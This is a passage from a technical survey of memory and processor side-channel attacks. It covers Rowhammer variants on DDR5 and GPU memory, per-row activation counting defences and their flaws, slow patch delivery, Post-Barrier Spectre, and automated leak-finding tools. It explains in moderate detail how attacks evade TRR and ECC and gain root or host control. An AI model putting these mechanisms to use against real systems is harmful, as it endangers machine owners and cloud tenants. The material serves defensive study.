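Many servers have memory with error-correcting codes (ECC), which store extra bits alongside the data. The usual kind corrects one wrong bit in a word and detects two. A tiny code that stores each bit four times works the same way:

| Stored word | After the flips | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0001 | Corrects it to 0000 |
| 0000 | 0011 | Reports an error it can't correct |
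| 0000 | 0111 | "Corrects" it to 1111 |

In the last case, three flips bring the word closer to a different valid word, and the computer carries on with the wrong data. Real codes use far fewer extra bits, but three flips can defeat them in the same way.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) repairs one flipped bit in a word and detects two, so an attacker has to flip three at once to avoid detection. The ECCploit attack (2019) did this on DDR3 servers. A read takes measurably longer when ECC corrects an error, so the attacker can find vulnerable cells one at a time, letting ECC repair each flip, and then flip three in the same word together. ECC.fail later attacked DDR4 servers. ECC is still worth having because it makes an attack slower and more likely to crash the machine, but it was designed for accidental errors, which rarely flip three bits in one word.

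### Phoenix

DDR5 looked much stronger at first. In 2024, the ZenHammer attack produced flips on only one of ten DDR5 devices, according to SecurityWeek. In *Phoenix* (2026), made public in September 2025, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues reverse-engineered the new TRR and showed that this was because it had far fewer blind spots, spread over many refresh intervals. An attacker has to follow thousands of refreshes exactly to hit them.

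Existing attack methods could not reliably stay synchronized with memory refreshes. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of missing each refresh, the chance of tracking 2,000 in a row is about 14%. The Phoenix attack detects when it has missed a refresh and shifts its pattern to compensate. It flipped bits on all 15 modules tested and gained root (full administrator) access on a production machine with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. DDR5 chips also correct some errors internally, but Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reports that this did not stop the attack.

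Marazzi and colleagues ran the Phoenix attack on a single AMD platform, and all 15 modules came from SK Hynix. They warned against assuming that other manufacturers' modules are safe, SecurityWeek reported. The warning is sensible, although nobody has yet shown that Phoenix works on those modules. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes the open test platforms that made the analysis possible and says that work on other hardware continues.

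### AMD's repair for DDR5

AMD published its notice on Phoenix on 15 September 2025, when it had already begun releasing firmware updates for desktop and laptop computers (Vulners, *Phoenix*, 2025). The change attracted wider attention a year later, when it became the default on many motherboards. *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* (Antipov, 2026) reports that new firmware replaces the normal refresh mode with a "Mixed Refresh Mode", which also uses shorter kinds of refresh.

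According to that article's headline, AMD slowed down DDR5, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The often-cited 8.4% slowdown comes from the Phoenix team's test of tripling the refresh rate, which stopped their attack. As Antipov points out, AMD uses a different mechanism, so the figure doesn't apply to it.

Owners who tune their memory by hand may notice crashes before they notice a slowdown. According to ASUS notes quoted by Wccftech, the processor used to ignore two of the refresh timings users could set, but now enforces them. Values that are too short can cause failed starts, hardware errors and crashes. Switching back to the old mode may restore stability but removes the protection. Antipov says no Rowhammer attacks have been confirmed outside research, so some owners may prefer the old mode.

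The repair is a reasonable emergency measure, but a more sophisticated hammering pattern might still work because the repair relies on the same undisclosed Target Row Refresh (TRR) mechanism.

### Graphics memory

Graphics cards use a different kind of memory, GDDR, and nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on Nvidia's cards until 2025. That year, GPUHammer flipped a few bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6, and used them to ruin the accuracy of AI models. A single flip can be enough, because in the common 16-bit format for storing fractions, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

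Three more attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, followed in April 2026, and all of them used the graphics card to take control of the whole computer. Like a processor, a graphics card has page tables, and a few bits in each entry determine whether it points to the card's own memory or the computer's main memory. An attacker who can edit the entries can therefore try to reach the kernel in main memory. An IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, blocked GDDRHammer and GeForge but not GPUBreach.

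These attacks caused so few flips that ECC could correct them, and Nvidia recommended switching it on. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, showed that this was not enough. Their table of earlier results, combined with their own for the same card, gives a sense of the jump:

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined an AI model's accuracy |
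| GeForge | 18 | Control of the computer with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the computer with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the computer with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the computer with ECC on |

According to the paper's headline, GPUThor causes up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks, but that figure compares GPUThor's results on an A5000 with GPUHammer's on an A6000. On the A6000, GPUThor causes about 7,200 times as many flips as GPUHammer and 150 times as many as GDDRHammer.

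Earlier attacks had opened aggressors and decoys about equally often. It is hard to open aggressors more often than decoys because the card merges repeated requests for the same data into a single opening. Lin and colleagues avoided this by spreading the requests over separate groups of threads and over different cache lines in the same row. They also found that TRR acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, not in every one as previous attackers had assumed. Their longest pattern covers six intervals, hammering the aggressors among decoys for the first five and opening only decoys in the sixth. Altogether, each aggressor gets 6.6 times as many openings as in the earlier patterns.

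With ECC switched on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one forced a reset. These resets alone let an attacker keep a card out of use more than a fifth of the time. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card marked itself as defective and eligible for replacement under warranty.

Taking control required more preparation. The attacker spent four days looking for cells that flip together in the same word, which was easier because the card lets ordinary programs read its count of corrected errors. Of the 94 double errors that the team found on the card, 26 could corrupt a page table in a way the attacker could use. ECC detects double errors, but the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it shuts the program down, and the attack on the host took less than one millisecond. That version works only with the IOMMU off, as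 it often is by default on Ubuntu Linux. The team also found one triple error, which ECC silently "corrected" to a wrong value, and used it to take over the host even with the IOMMU on. After this preparation, the attacker gained the ability to read and write arbitrary memory in under two minutes.

Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker had sole use of the card for the takeover with ECC on, so they have not shown that it can be used to steal another cloud customer's data. They also found no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tried, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM, the memory in many data-centre AI chips. This may be because the TRR designs differ, or because some GDDR6X chips use refresh management. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reported that no patch was available for the affected cards.

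### Refresh management

Refresh management (RFM) gives the memory chip more time to protect against Rowhammer. The controller counts how many times it opens rows in each bank, and when the count reaches a limit, it sends a command that lets the chip refresh rows at risk. The chip still has to identify those rows. Because the count covers the whole bank, the controller can't use it to distinguish an attack from harmless activity. If the limit is 32, opening 32 different rows once each causes a pause, just as opening a single row 32 times does.

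Reports disagree about whether DDR5 systems use RFM. AMD's response to ZenHammer lists several processor families whose memory controllers support it, including Ryzen 7000. In *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, Sims cites studies saying that processors have yet to implement it. Both could be nearly right, because a controller may support RFM commands without ever sending them. Marazzi and colleagues found that the DDR5 systems they studied relied on better TRR rather than RFM commands.

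### Counting every opening

Per-row activation counting (PRAC) lets a memory chip count each row's activations instead of guessing which rows are being hammered. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, added it to DDR5 in 2024. Each row has extra cells that hold a counter, and *PVAC* (2026) explains that the chip reads the counter, adds one and writes it back every time the row closes. Because every row has its own counter, there is no small tracker that an attacker could flood with decoys.

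Qureshi and Qazi (2024), in *MOAT*, designed a version that raises an alert when a row's count reaches 64. The timings in *Loaded Dice* (2026) show what happens next in the simplest setting:

| Step | Time | Row's counter |
|---|---|---|
| The row reaches its limit and the chip raises the alert | 0 | 64 |
| The controller may continue normal traffic, enough for three more openings | Up to 180 nanoseconds | 67 |
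| The controller sends one RFM command and all traffic on that memory channel stops | 350 nanoseconds | 67 |
| During the pause, the chip refreshes the row's neighbours and resets the counter | | 0 |

It looks as if no row could ever get past 67, but an attacker can do better by using many rows. There is time in one refresh period to open about 10,000 rows almost 64 times each. The attacker then starts pushing them over the limit. Each alert allows about four more openings, three before the pause and one that the standard requires before the next alert, while the pause deals with only one row. For every four rows that the attacker raises by one, the chip therefore resets one and leaves three. After each round, three-quarters of the rows remain, with counts one higher:

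10,000 × (3/4)³² ≈ 1

The last row remains after 32 rounds, with 64 + 32 = 96 openings, and three more before the final pause bring it to 99. This rough calculation omits some timing details but matches Qureshi and Qazi's result that their design protects memory with a threshold of 99. *QPRAC* describes another version that is secure down to a threshold of 71.

These limits are far below the 4,800 openings that flipped bits in phone memory, so PRAC could still protect much weaker chips. Its main drawback is that updating the counter makes every row take longer to close, which slows memory even when nobody is attacking. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) puts the average slowdown at 8.4%, the same as for tripling the refresh rate. *QPRAC* reports only 0.8%, but that figure probably covers only the pauses and not the slower closing.

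*From Fleet to Lab* proposes putting the defence in the memory controller instead. Its designs add no overhead in normal use, and one of them slows programs by 4.3% during an attack. A controller can't detect when the chip refreshes any particular row, so it needs a wider safety margin. But it could protect DDR5 modules that people already own if they got a new processor.

### Flaws in the counting designs

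The standard sets out how counters and alerts work, but lets each manufacturer decide which rows to repair and when to reset a counter. These decisions have already caused several problems.

Panopticon, the earlier design on which PRAC is based, queues rows that reach the limit and repairs them in order of arrival. An attacker can keep hammering a row while it waits. With the limit set to 128, Qureshi and Qazi opened a row 1,150 times before it was repaired, about nine times the limit. *QPRAC* instead repairs the row with the highest count first.

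In *AutoPRAC*, Qu and Saileshwar (2026) found a flaw in MOAT too. They used a model checker, a program that explores a simplified design's possible states, and found that MOAT's rule for resetting counters can miss up to 34 openings beyond the threshold. That is less than 1% of the limit for a chip that fails at 4,800 openings, and a slightly lower threshold would make up for it, but it is about a third of the limit for a chip that fails at 99. MOAT's designers had published their design and analysed it carefully, so manufacturers who keep their designs secret have probably made similar mistakes.

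PRAC can also leak information. Its counters record the victim's activity along with the attacker's, and any program using the memory channel can detect the pause after an alert. Suppose an attacker and a victim share a row and the limit is 64. If the attacker causes an alert after opening the row 40 times, the victim must have opened it about 24 times. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) calls this attack PRACLeak and demonstrates it in simulation, as a covert channel and against the table-based version of AES. It proposes pausing at fixed times, regardless of what programs do. This works for the same reason as padding in time protection, and it slows programs by 3.4% on memory with a threshold of 1,024.

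*JENGA* (2026) describes an attack on systems that have to respond by a deadline, such as the controls in a car. When the chip refreshes a row during a repair, that row's counter also goes up, which can trigger further repairs. Counting these refreshes makes sense because Half-Double exploited uncounted ones, but it also lets an attacker cause a chain of pauses. In the example above, a pause after every four openings would stop the channel for more than 60% of the time. The data would stay correct, but receiving it too late may be as bad for a brake controller as receiving corrupted data.

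Designers can fix all of these problems while keeping exact counting. The gap in TRR is different, because there the chip fails to identify which rows are under attack.

### Why the safe number is uncertain

PRAC can guarantee that a row is opened no more than a set number of times before the chip refreshes its neighbours. This protects the data only if that number is too low to cause errors in the neighbours, which is hard to know because of an effect called RowPress. Luo, Olgun and colleagues (2023) found in *RowPress* that keeping a row open for longer also disturbs its neighbours. In their tests on 164 DDR4 chips, this reduced the number of openings needed to cause an error by a factor of ten to a hundred under realistic conditions. In extreme cases, one very long opening was enough.

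A counter that adds one each time a row is opened would not account for how long the row stays open. The chip could instead count a long opening as several short ones, or the memory controller could close rows sooner. Closing rows sooner slows memory access, because programs often read from the same row several times in succession.

The threshold also differs from chip to chip and from row to row. Lin and colleagues found five times as many flips per gigabyte on an A5000 as on an A4000, though both are from the same generation. A manufacturer therefore has to set the limit for the weakest row in any chip it sells. Olgun and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Read Disturbance*, measured the same rows repeatedly and found that their thresholds changed unpredictably. A row's lowest value sometimes appeared only after tens of thousands of measurements, and its highest could be 3.5 times the lowest.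 A factory can't test billions of rows that many times, so it needs a generous margin.

Lin and colleagues also mention ColumnDisturb, a recently discovered effect that spreads along a memory chip's columns. It can reach up to 3,072 rows, most of them far from the row the attacker opens, so refreshing the nearest neighbours doesn't protect them. So far, the effect is much weaker than Rowhammer, and ordinary refreshes handle most of it, but unexpected effects like this can make a correct proof of security irrelevant.

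### Memory with a guaranteed threshold

Exact counting does prevent attackers from evading the tracker. If the counters work as specified, a limit such as 99 holds for any sequence of reads, so even an attacker far more capable than any human can't exceed it. Of the processor and memory defences covered so far, this is among those that best fit the closability claim. The physical threshold is still an assumption, but engineers routinely handle such uncertainty with safety margins. The 8.4% slowdown is also modest compared with that of blocking all speculation.

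Customers can't yet rely on PRAC. *From Fleet to Lab* notes that it is still optional for DDR5, and no manufacturer appears to advertise a module that has it, let alone one with a guaranteed threshold. Marazzi and colleagues, whose attack defeated the best TRR on sale, think future devices must have a principled defence, such as counting row activations.

A manufacturer could test the idea by selling PRAC memory with a written guarantee that no row will lose data below a stated number of openings. The guarantee would have to cover how long rows stay open, all operating temperatures and several years of ageing. Independent teams would buy several hundred modules from different batches and use open test platforms like Google's to measure how many openings the weakest rows survive with the repairs switched off. They would also spend a year or two attacking complete computers at their default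 settings, with everything switched on.

If no errors got through and the weakest rows had a comfortable margin, memory would have a defence that people can rely on without keeping its design secret. If a few rows failed below the promised number of activations, the manufacturer could lower the limit, as long as the extra pauses didn't take up too much of the memory's time. It would be more serious if an error appeared even though every counter was correct and every nearby row had been recently refreshed. That would mean counting had stopped Rowhammer but data could still be corrupted in another way, and it would give supporters of the inexhaustibility claim their best example outside the processor.

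## Deployed processors that repairs do not reach

Memory with exact counters will protect only computers bought with it. The modules that Phoenix defeated will stay in use, and its discoverers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), expect them to "remain vulnerable for many years" because nobody can update a memory chip. Processor makers can change more after a sale, but their repairs also miss many machines, so attackers can still use old leaks on them.

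### Four places to make a repair

| Place | How it reaches a machine | How long it usually takes |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | The owner buys a new processor | A year or more until the first repaired chip, then years until owners replace the old ones |
| Microcode | The equipment maker puts it in a firmware update, or the operating system loads it | Weeks to many months |
| Operating system or hypervisor | The owner installs an ordinary update and restarts | Days to weeks, if developers had private warning |
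| Application | The developer changes or recompiles the program | Days for a browser, never for abandoned software |

Many flaws need repairs in more than one place. Microsoft tells Windows users that full protection against speculative attacks requires both microcode and software updates. Retpoline, the early defence for indirect branches, works only in programs recompiled to use it. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) calls this requirement a potentially significant barrier for old or closed-source code.

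A processor loses its microcode updates when the power goes off, so they must be reloaded at every start. Linux kernel documentation's *Old Microcode* explains that Linux distributions usually deliver Intel's files with their normal updates, so owners needn't wait for the equipment maker. Owners can't bypass the equipment maker this way when the flaw is in the start-up firmware itself.

### From a private report to the last machine

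Phoenix shows how long a repair can take to reach deployed machines. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers told SK Hynix, processor makers and the major cloud providers in early June 2025. AMD's firmware followed in September, and many motherboards adopted the new refresh mode by default about a year later. Some machines may never get it, because some owners never install firmware and some motherboard makers stop publishing it. Almost all system vendors had also changed refresh settings after the first Rowhammer paper in 2014. They raised the refresh rate, which *Retrospective* (2023) calls "the only practical lever" for memory already in use.

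Equipment makers account for much of the delay. AMD dated its microcode fix for CVE-2024-56161, a flaw in how its processors check microcode signatures, to November 2024. Binarly (2025) reported that by 13 February 2025 only Dell, HPE, MSI and ASUS had released updates containing the fix, and that these covered a small fraction of devices. Binarly sells firmware scanning, so it benefits from such findings, but AMD's own dates also show long delays.

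A bulletin from AMD (2026) lists when the company gave equipment makers each repair for its EPYC server processors. One flaw, CVE-2025-29950, lets a privileged attacker overwrite memory that belongs to the firmware. It isn't a side channel, but the repair takes the same route:

| Date | Recipients of the repair |
|---|---|
| 27 June 2025 | Makers of servers with EPYC 9004 |
| 14 August 2025 | Makers of servers with EPYC 7002 |
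| 10 December 2025 | Makers of embedded devices with EPYC 7002 |
| 2 January 2026 | Makers of embedded devices with EPYC 3000 |
| 10 February 2026 | AMD publishes the flaw |

Firmware for embedded devices with the 7002 arrived almost four months later than firmware for servers with the same generation of processor. Each equipment maker then had to test and distribute it. The repairs for Mior and Skyfall must go through the same steps.

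### What software repairs cost

Many repairs do extra work each time a program enters the kernel, so the slowdown depends on how often that happens. If a repair adds 400 nanoseconds per entry, a simulation that enters the kernel 1,000 times a second loses 0.04% of its time, while a busy database that enters it 500,000 times a second loses 20%. The repair for VMScape adds a barrier between leaving a virtual machine and returning to the program that manages it, so workloads that switch often between the two slow down the most, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-40300*.

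The Retbleed paper measured an overhead of 14% for the repair on AMD processors and 39% on Intel's. Intel warned that the repair for Downfall could add up to 50% overhead in some workloads. That repair slows programs that often gather scattered values from memory but hardly affects others. TechSpot reports that early tests on server and laptop chips found significant slowdowns.

Newer processors avoid some of this overhead. A processor that isn't vulnerable to Meltdown doesn't need to switch page tables at every kernel entry. Intel's first hardware defence for indirect branches, IBRS, also needed work at each switch between user and kernel, but the enhanced version stays on permanently. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* notes that Branch History Injection bypassed the enhanced version. Kernels on many of those chips therefore now also clear the branch history in software.

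| Flaw | First generations with a repair in silicon |
|---|---|
| Meltdown and Foreshadow | Some of Intel's ninth-generation Core chips (2018), Cascade Lake servers (2019) |
| MDS buffer leaks | Later revisions of Cascade Lake, Ice Lake (2019) |
| Retbleed | Intel's ninth Core generation (2018), AMD's Zen 3 (2020) |
| Downfall | Intel's Alder Lake (2021), Sapphire Rapids servers (2023) |
| Spectre variant 1 | None |

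### Post-Barrier Spectre

Even a repair that arrives on time can be faulty. Intel's first microcode for Spectre variant 2 made computers with chips from Sandy Bridge to Kaby Lake restart frequently, according to Security Affairs' *Microsoft released Windows Updates that include Intel’s Spectre microcode patches*. Owners noticed the restarts at once, but in normal use nobody would notice the faults involved in Post-Barrier Spectre, which Wikner and Razavi (2025) made public in October 2024 in *Breaking the Barrier*.

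The barrier is IBPB, a command that should clear a processor's indirect branch predictions, including those for returns. Hypervisors use it when they switch between virtual processors, and a program can set Linux to use it when switching to or from that program.

Wikner planted a false prediction, ran the barrier and checked whether the processor still followed the prediction. He tested jumps and returns, each with predictions based on recent branch history and with predictions based on the branch's address alone. The barrier worked in every case except returns predicted by address alone, where the false prediction showed up 155 times in 1,000 rounds, compared with 324 without the barrier. The fault was in the microcode of Intel's 12th to 14th Core generations and its 5th and 6th Xeon generations.

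To show that this mattered, Wikner attacked a small program that Linux uses to check the administrator's password. The program loads the password hash before anyone has typed a password, and the attack, running in another process, read the hash. Wikner believes this was the first complete Spectre attack between processes on a real program. The program hadn't enabled the barrier, and enabling it wouldn't have helped. Chrome was the only program he found that did enable it, so developers had mostly ignored a repair available to applications for years.

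AMD's older barrier didn't clear predictions for returns. Linux could run the barrier on every kernel entry as its strictest defence against several attacks, but the routine that ran it ended with a return, which an attacker's prediction could still misdirect. An account posted by sktt (2024), also titled *Breaking the Barrier*, says that this gap revived the Inception attack and leaked the administrator's password hash on Zen 1+ and Zen 2.

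Intel released corrected microcode earlier in 2024, before the findings became public. AMD considered this a software bug because it had described its barrier's behaviour in a November 2022 advisory (The Hacker News, 2024). That is partly fair, since the kernel relied on the barrier to clear return predictions, which it didn't do on older AMD chips. But Intel's barrier and the one in AMD's newest processors do clear them, and a command that behaves differently on different chips makes this mistake more likely. Slashdot's *Spectre Flaws Still Haunt Intel, AMD as Researchers Found Fresh Attack Method* quotes the researchers as still working with Linux developers on a patch in October 2024, almost two years after AMD's advisory.

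The barrier has needed more fixes since, though none of the mistakes involved a new kind of leak. In April 2025 the Linux kernel (2025) received another correction to how its barrier routine clears return predictions. Intel improved the barrier again in microcode after Training Solo, according to heise online's *Perfectly implemented safeguards undermined*. In January 2026 Christopherson (2026) reported in *KVM* that Linux's hypervisor left out the barrier when a virtual processor moved back to a physical core it had used before, so one task inside a virtual machine could influence another's predictions.

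### Repairs that vendors decline to make

Old processors eventually stop getting repairs. In April 2018 Intel stopped developing microcode fixes for Spectre variant 2 for several processor families, most of them launched between 2007 and 2010. It said that many of these processors were in closed systems, where an attacker would have trouble running code.

A vendor can have good reason not to fix a flaw. AMD's 2026 bulletin lists "no fix planned" for a debug interface flaw in its two oldest EPYC generations, although that flaw has the highest severity score in the bulletin. AMD explains that these chips lack SEV-SNP, so an attacker who can reach the interface already controls the machine and gains nothing. AMD's decision on another flaw, which could let a virtual machine disrupt its host, is harder to defend. EPYC 7002 servers have a workaround in their settings, but AMD plans no repair for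 the embedded version.

### Users who switch repairs off

Owners may also decide that a repair isn't worth the lost speed. In 2025 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, and Intel agreed to drop Spectre protections from the software that runs general calculations on Intel's graphics processors, which made some of those calculations up to 20% faster. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* reports that the change affects only that software, and Tom's Hardware's *Disabling Intel Graphics Security Mitigations boosts compute performance* says that Intel already used the same setting itself.

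*Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the companies' argument that the kernel already deals with Spectre, so the second layer added too little security to justify the loss of speed. Schneier agrees with the trade-off, which seems sensible for people with a standard kernel. The software warns people whose modified kernel lacks the patches.

Linux now lets administrators choose which defences to switch off by type of threat. *Attack Vector Controls*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes options that switch off all defences against attacks from user to kernel, from one user to another, or from a virtual machine to its host. Previously, administrators had to understand each flaw separately, and Oracle's guide to Spectre variant 2 alone opens with 21 names and abbreviations. Kaplan (2025) explains in *Documentation/x86* that risks to the kernel and risks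 to users' programs need separate controls because developers can change the kernel's code to reduce the risk to it, but usually can't do the same for users' programs.

A company whose server runs only its own programs might switch off the user-to-kernel defences. An intruder who took over one of those programs through an ordinary software bug could then use Spectre to read the kernel's memory. An old setting for a single flaw, such as one that disables the Retbleed repair, can also cause trouble because it overrides the new controls.

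### Counting exposed machines

Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) surveyed real computers for Rowhammer in *FLIPPYRAM*. They prepared about 3,000 USB sticks with a test that runs without expert help, and also offered the test online. In the first half of 2025 they received 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers, 93 of which (11.3%) had bit flips.

| Memory | Sets of results | With bit flips |
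|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | 302 | 82 (27.2%) |
| DDR4 | 502 | 44 (8.8%) |
| DDR5 | 83 | 0 |
| Other or unknown | 119 | 0 |

The absence of bit flips on DDR5 is weak evidence that it is safe, because the test included no tool known to work on it. The tools also worked poorly on AMD systems, flipping bits in 1.3% of tests, compared with 15.8% on Intel. Most tools must work out how the computer maps addresses to memory rows before they can hammer the right ones, and they managed this in only 453 tests. Heckel and colleagues divide the 126 tests with flips by these 453 to get 27.8%. But their breakdown by processor implies that 29 of the 126 had no such mapping, so the share should be 97 of 453, or about 21%.

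Three-hour tests found bit flips 4.7% of the time, and 60-hour tests found them 30.7% of the time. Heckel and colleagues conclude that short tests miss vulnerable machines. That is plausible, but the 60-hour tests took place in their own university's computer rooms, where many machines had the same kind of memory, so the difference may not be due to test length alone.

The survey probably underestimates how much memory is vulnerable, but it may overestimate how many computers an attacker could take over. Several tools needed unusually large memory pages, which ordinary programs often can't get, and the test only tried to flip bits, not to take over the computer. The participants were also mostly students and people interested in security. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* contrasts the lack of known attacks outside academia with the 2014 study, in which 110 of 129 modules were vulnerable.

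### Clouds and small devices

Large cloud companies are in the best position to handle these flaws. They often hear about them months before the public, as with Phoenix, and can restart their fleets on their own schedule. They can also rent a whole machine to one customer and choose which memory to buy. *Are We Susceptible to Rowhammer?* (2020) describes a way for them to test their own servers, and in its experiments one vendor's modules had far fewer bit flips than the other two vendors'. But these companies also keep old processors in service, as Hertogh and colleagues showed in 2025 by using a 2018 flaw to steal a key on Google's cloud.

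Embedded and home devices get repairs later, if at all. But many embedded devices run one fixed program, and a speculative attack is useless to someone who can't run code on the device. A factory controller with no repairs may therefore be safer than a fully updated laptop whose browser runs code from every page it visits. Home computers get firmware updates late and run code from untrusted web pages, so they depend heavily on the browser's own defences.

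### Exposure by processor generation

There seems to be no public survey of Spectre repairs comparable to the one for Rowhammer. Much of the data for one already exists on individual machines, because Linux lists a computer's status for each major processor flaw and marks the computer as vulnerable if its microcode is out of date. A survey that relied on that mark alone would overstate the danger, because the mark also covers missing updates that have nothing to do with security.

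Operating system makers could collect these reports from volunteers and publish them every few months by processor generation and type of device. The reports would need to include which repairs users had switched off and whether the machine runs other people's code. One survey wouldn't be enough, because it couldn't distinguish machines that get a repair late from machines that can never get it. Suppose 30% of machines lack a repair after a year. If 70% of the remaining machines get it each year, fewer than 3% of all machines will still be exposed after three years. But if 28% of all machines can never get it, about 28% will still be exposed.

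Slow delivery of repairs would be a temporary problem if, within two or three years, only a few per cent of the machines that run untrusted code were still exposed. If that share levelled off at 20% or 30%, attackers would have easy targets for as long as those machines lasted, even if designers closed the leaks in new ones.

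## What automated search and AI change

An attacker can use known flaws to break into a machine that never received its repairs, but may need to find a new leak to break into a repaired one. People have found most leaks by hand, according to *TREVEX* (2026), a paper from the CISPA research centre, but programs can now do part of this work. This could support the inexhaustibility claim if attackers use the programs to find leaks faster than anyone can repair them, or speed up closure if chipmakers use them first.

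An automated search for leaks must generate tests and recognise when one reveals a leak. Recognition is harder for processors than for software. Software that crashes has usually gone wrong, but *Fuzzilicon* (Lenzen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a processor that raises an error is often behaving correctly.

### A second value in the cache

The TREVEX tool looks for data leaking between programs. According to SecWest's third-party analysis, *TREVEX and VVI* (2026), an attacking program and a victim program run on two threads of the same core and execute the same or similar instructions. Any hidden buffer an instruction uses will then probably hold some of the victim's data, so the researchers don't need to know which buffers exist.

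The attacking program uses the result of its instruction to choose a cache line. If the correct result is 5, only line 5 should be in the cache. If line 83 is there too, the processor briefly worked with a wrong value, which may have come from the victim.

The CISPA team tested 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and Zhaoxin for 25 hours each. On each chip, they ran 100 test cases for each of 14,000 instructions and repeated every case 100 times, for a total of 140 million runs. Their main discovery was a leak in the circuit that divides fractional numbers (the floating-point divider) in AMD's Zen and Zen+ processors. They report that an ordinary program, or even a malicious website, can use it to read the operating system's data.

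AMD (2026) gave the flaw a severity score of only 2.0, because the leak exposes a limited kind of data and privileged code rarely uses floating-point numbers. Operating systems can close the leak by setting one control bit. The first Zen chips went on sale in 2017, so the leak had gone unreported for about nine years.

The floating-point leak was not entirely new. Microsoft's list of leaks found with Revizor, the contract-testing tool, includes one in which dividing by zero briefly returns data from an earlier division. That discovery had already led to patches for Linux and other operating systems. The floating-point leak looks like the same mistake in a neighbouring circuit, much as Meltdown's cause was later found in other buffers.

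TREVEX also showed that a 2021 attack called floating-point value injection can be triggered in more ways than people had understood. In that attack, the processor needs help from microcode to finish a calculation and passes on a wrong result while it waits. Earlier examples all used abnormally small numbers as inputs. The CISPA team triggered the same behaviour on AMD chips from Zen to Zen 5 by multiplying two normal numbers whose product was too small to represent. AMD replied that its 2021 advice still works. SecWest agrees, but warns that some software may check only the inputs and miss the new trigger. The automated search found no new cause, but it helped defenders by showing which repairs were too narrow.

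### Comparing a program with a slower copy of itself

Lenzen and colleagues searched the microcode of one Intel processor, the Celeron N3350. Their tool, Fuzzilicon, starts with random bytes or with instructions taken from real software, changes them at random, and keeps the programs that reach new parts of the microcode. The researchers unlocked an engineering mode, which is closed on chips in normal use, and inserted their own probes to see which parts each program reached.

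The chip allows probes at only 32 locations at a time, so recording everything one test reaches would take 992 runs. The researchers first probe the locations where instructions begin, then follow only the branches the test could take, which cuts this to as few as 32 runs. The search reached the same coverage about eight times as fast with this feedback as without it.

Fuzzilicon detects flaws without needing a model of the chip. It runs each program twice, the second time with a fence after every instruction to prevent speculation and reordering. Both runs should leave the same values in the processor's registers, so if the values differ, the processor has probably made a mistake.

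The researchers' framework, which inserts probes, rediscovered µSpectre, a known flaw in which the processor mispredicts branches in its own microcode and transiently runs later instructions. This result is a little less impressive because the probes themselves can trigger speculation that would not otherwise happen. The researchers then used the framework to run chosen micro-operations transiently, and found two new flaws in which changes survived after the processor should have undone them. One could switch off every microcode patch on the chip, including security fixes. But the researchers had inserted the dangerous operations themselves, which an ordinary attacker can't do. Such an attacker would have to find a similar sequence in Intel's own microcode.

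Across all its runs, Fuzzilicon reached 2,867 of the 17,624 microcode locations where probes can go, or 16.27%. The unreached locations may contain nothing dangerous, but reaching a location once doesn't show that it is safe in every state. Comparing two copies of a program would also miss a typical Spectre attack, which leaves its trace in the cache and the correct values in the registers, so the copies would match.

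### An agent that learns where to look

Random changes are a slow way to search when the choices are so numerous. Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025), in *μRL*, had 12,598 instructions to choose from on an Intel Skylake-X chip, which gives about 10⁴¹ possible sequences of ten. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. Their agent builds a sequence one instruction at a time:

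Reward = (discarded work + bytes leaked) / number of instructions

The agent gets −10 if the sequence causes an error. To measure the leak, the researchers put a branch after the sequence, followed by code that leaves a known pattern in the cache. They run the test once with the branch condition true and once with it false. The code should run in only one of the two cases, so a pattern in both means that the processor ran it transiently. Finally, they add a fence before the branch and count the sequence as a leak if the pattern disappears.

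One study collected 27 days of data on Skylake-X and 20 on the newer Raptor Lake, and reports eight previously undocumented ways to start transient execution. Three worked on Skylake-X and seven on Raptor Lake. One involved SERIALIZE, an instruction meant to make the processor finish earlier work before it continues. On Raptor Lake, some sequences containing SERIALIZE still leaked, which matters for anyone who uses it as a barrier.

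People still did much of the thinking. Tol and colleagues designed the reward, chose which of the processor's event counters the agent could see, and worked out by hand what caused each leak. The bytes that leaked had been planted as part of the test. To show that an attacker could use one of the sequences, the researchers read a secret from kernel memory, but only after switching off Linux's main defence against Meltdown. The eight results are therefore possible components of an attack, and some may share a cause.

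### Language models

The agent in μRL used a language model only to turn instructions into numbers, at a total cost of $2.46. Language models do more in *uGen* (2026), which describes writing working demonstrations of microarchitectural attacks as an open problem for them. Its several cooperating agents identify what the underlying model doesn't know and look up guidance on the attack in question. The system therefore relies on expert material, and the attacks belong to known types. Success at writing these demonstrations would shorten the time between the publication of a leak and its use against machines that haven't been fixed, but it wouldn't show that a model can discover a leak.

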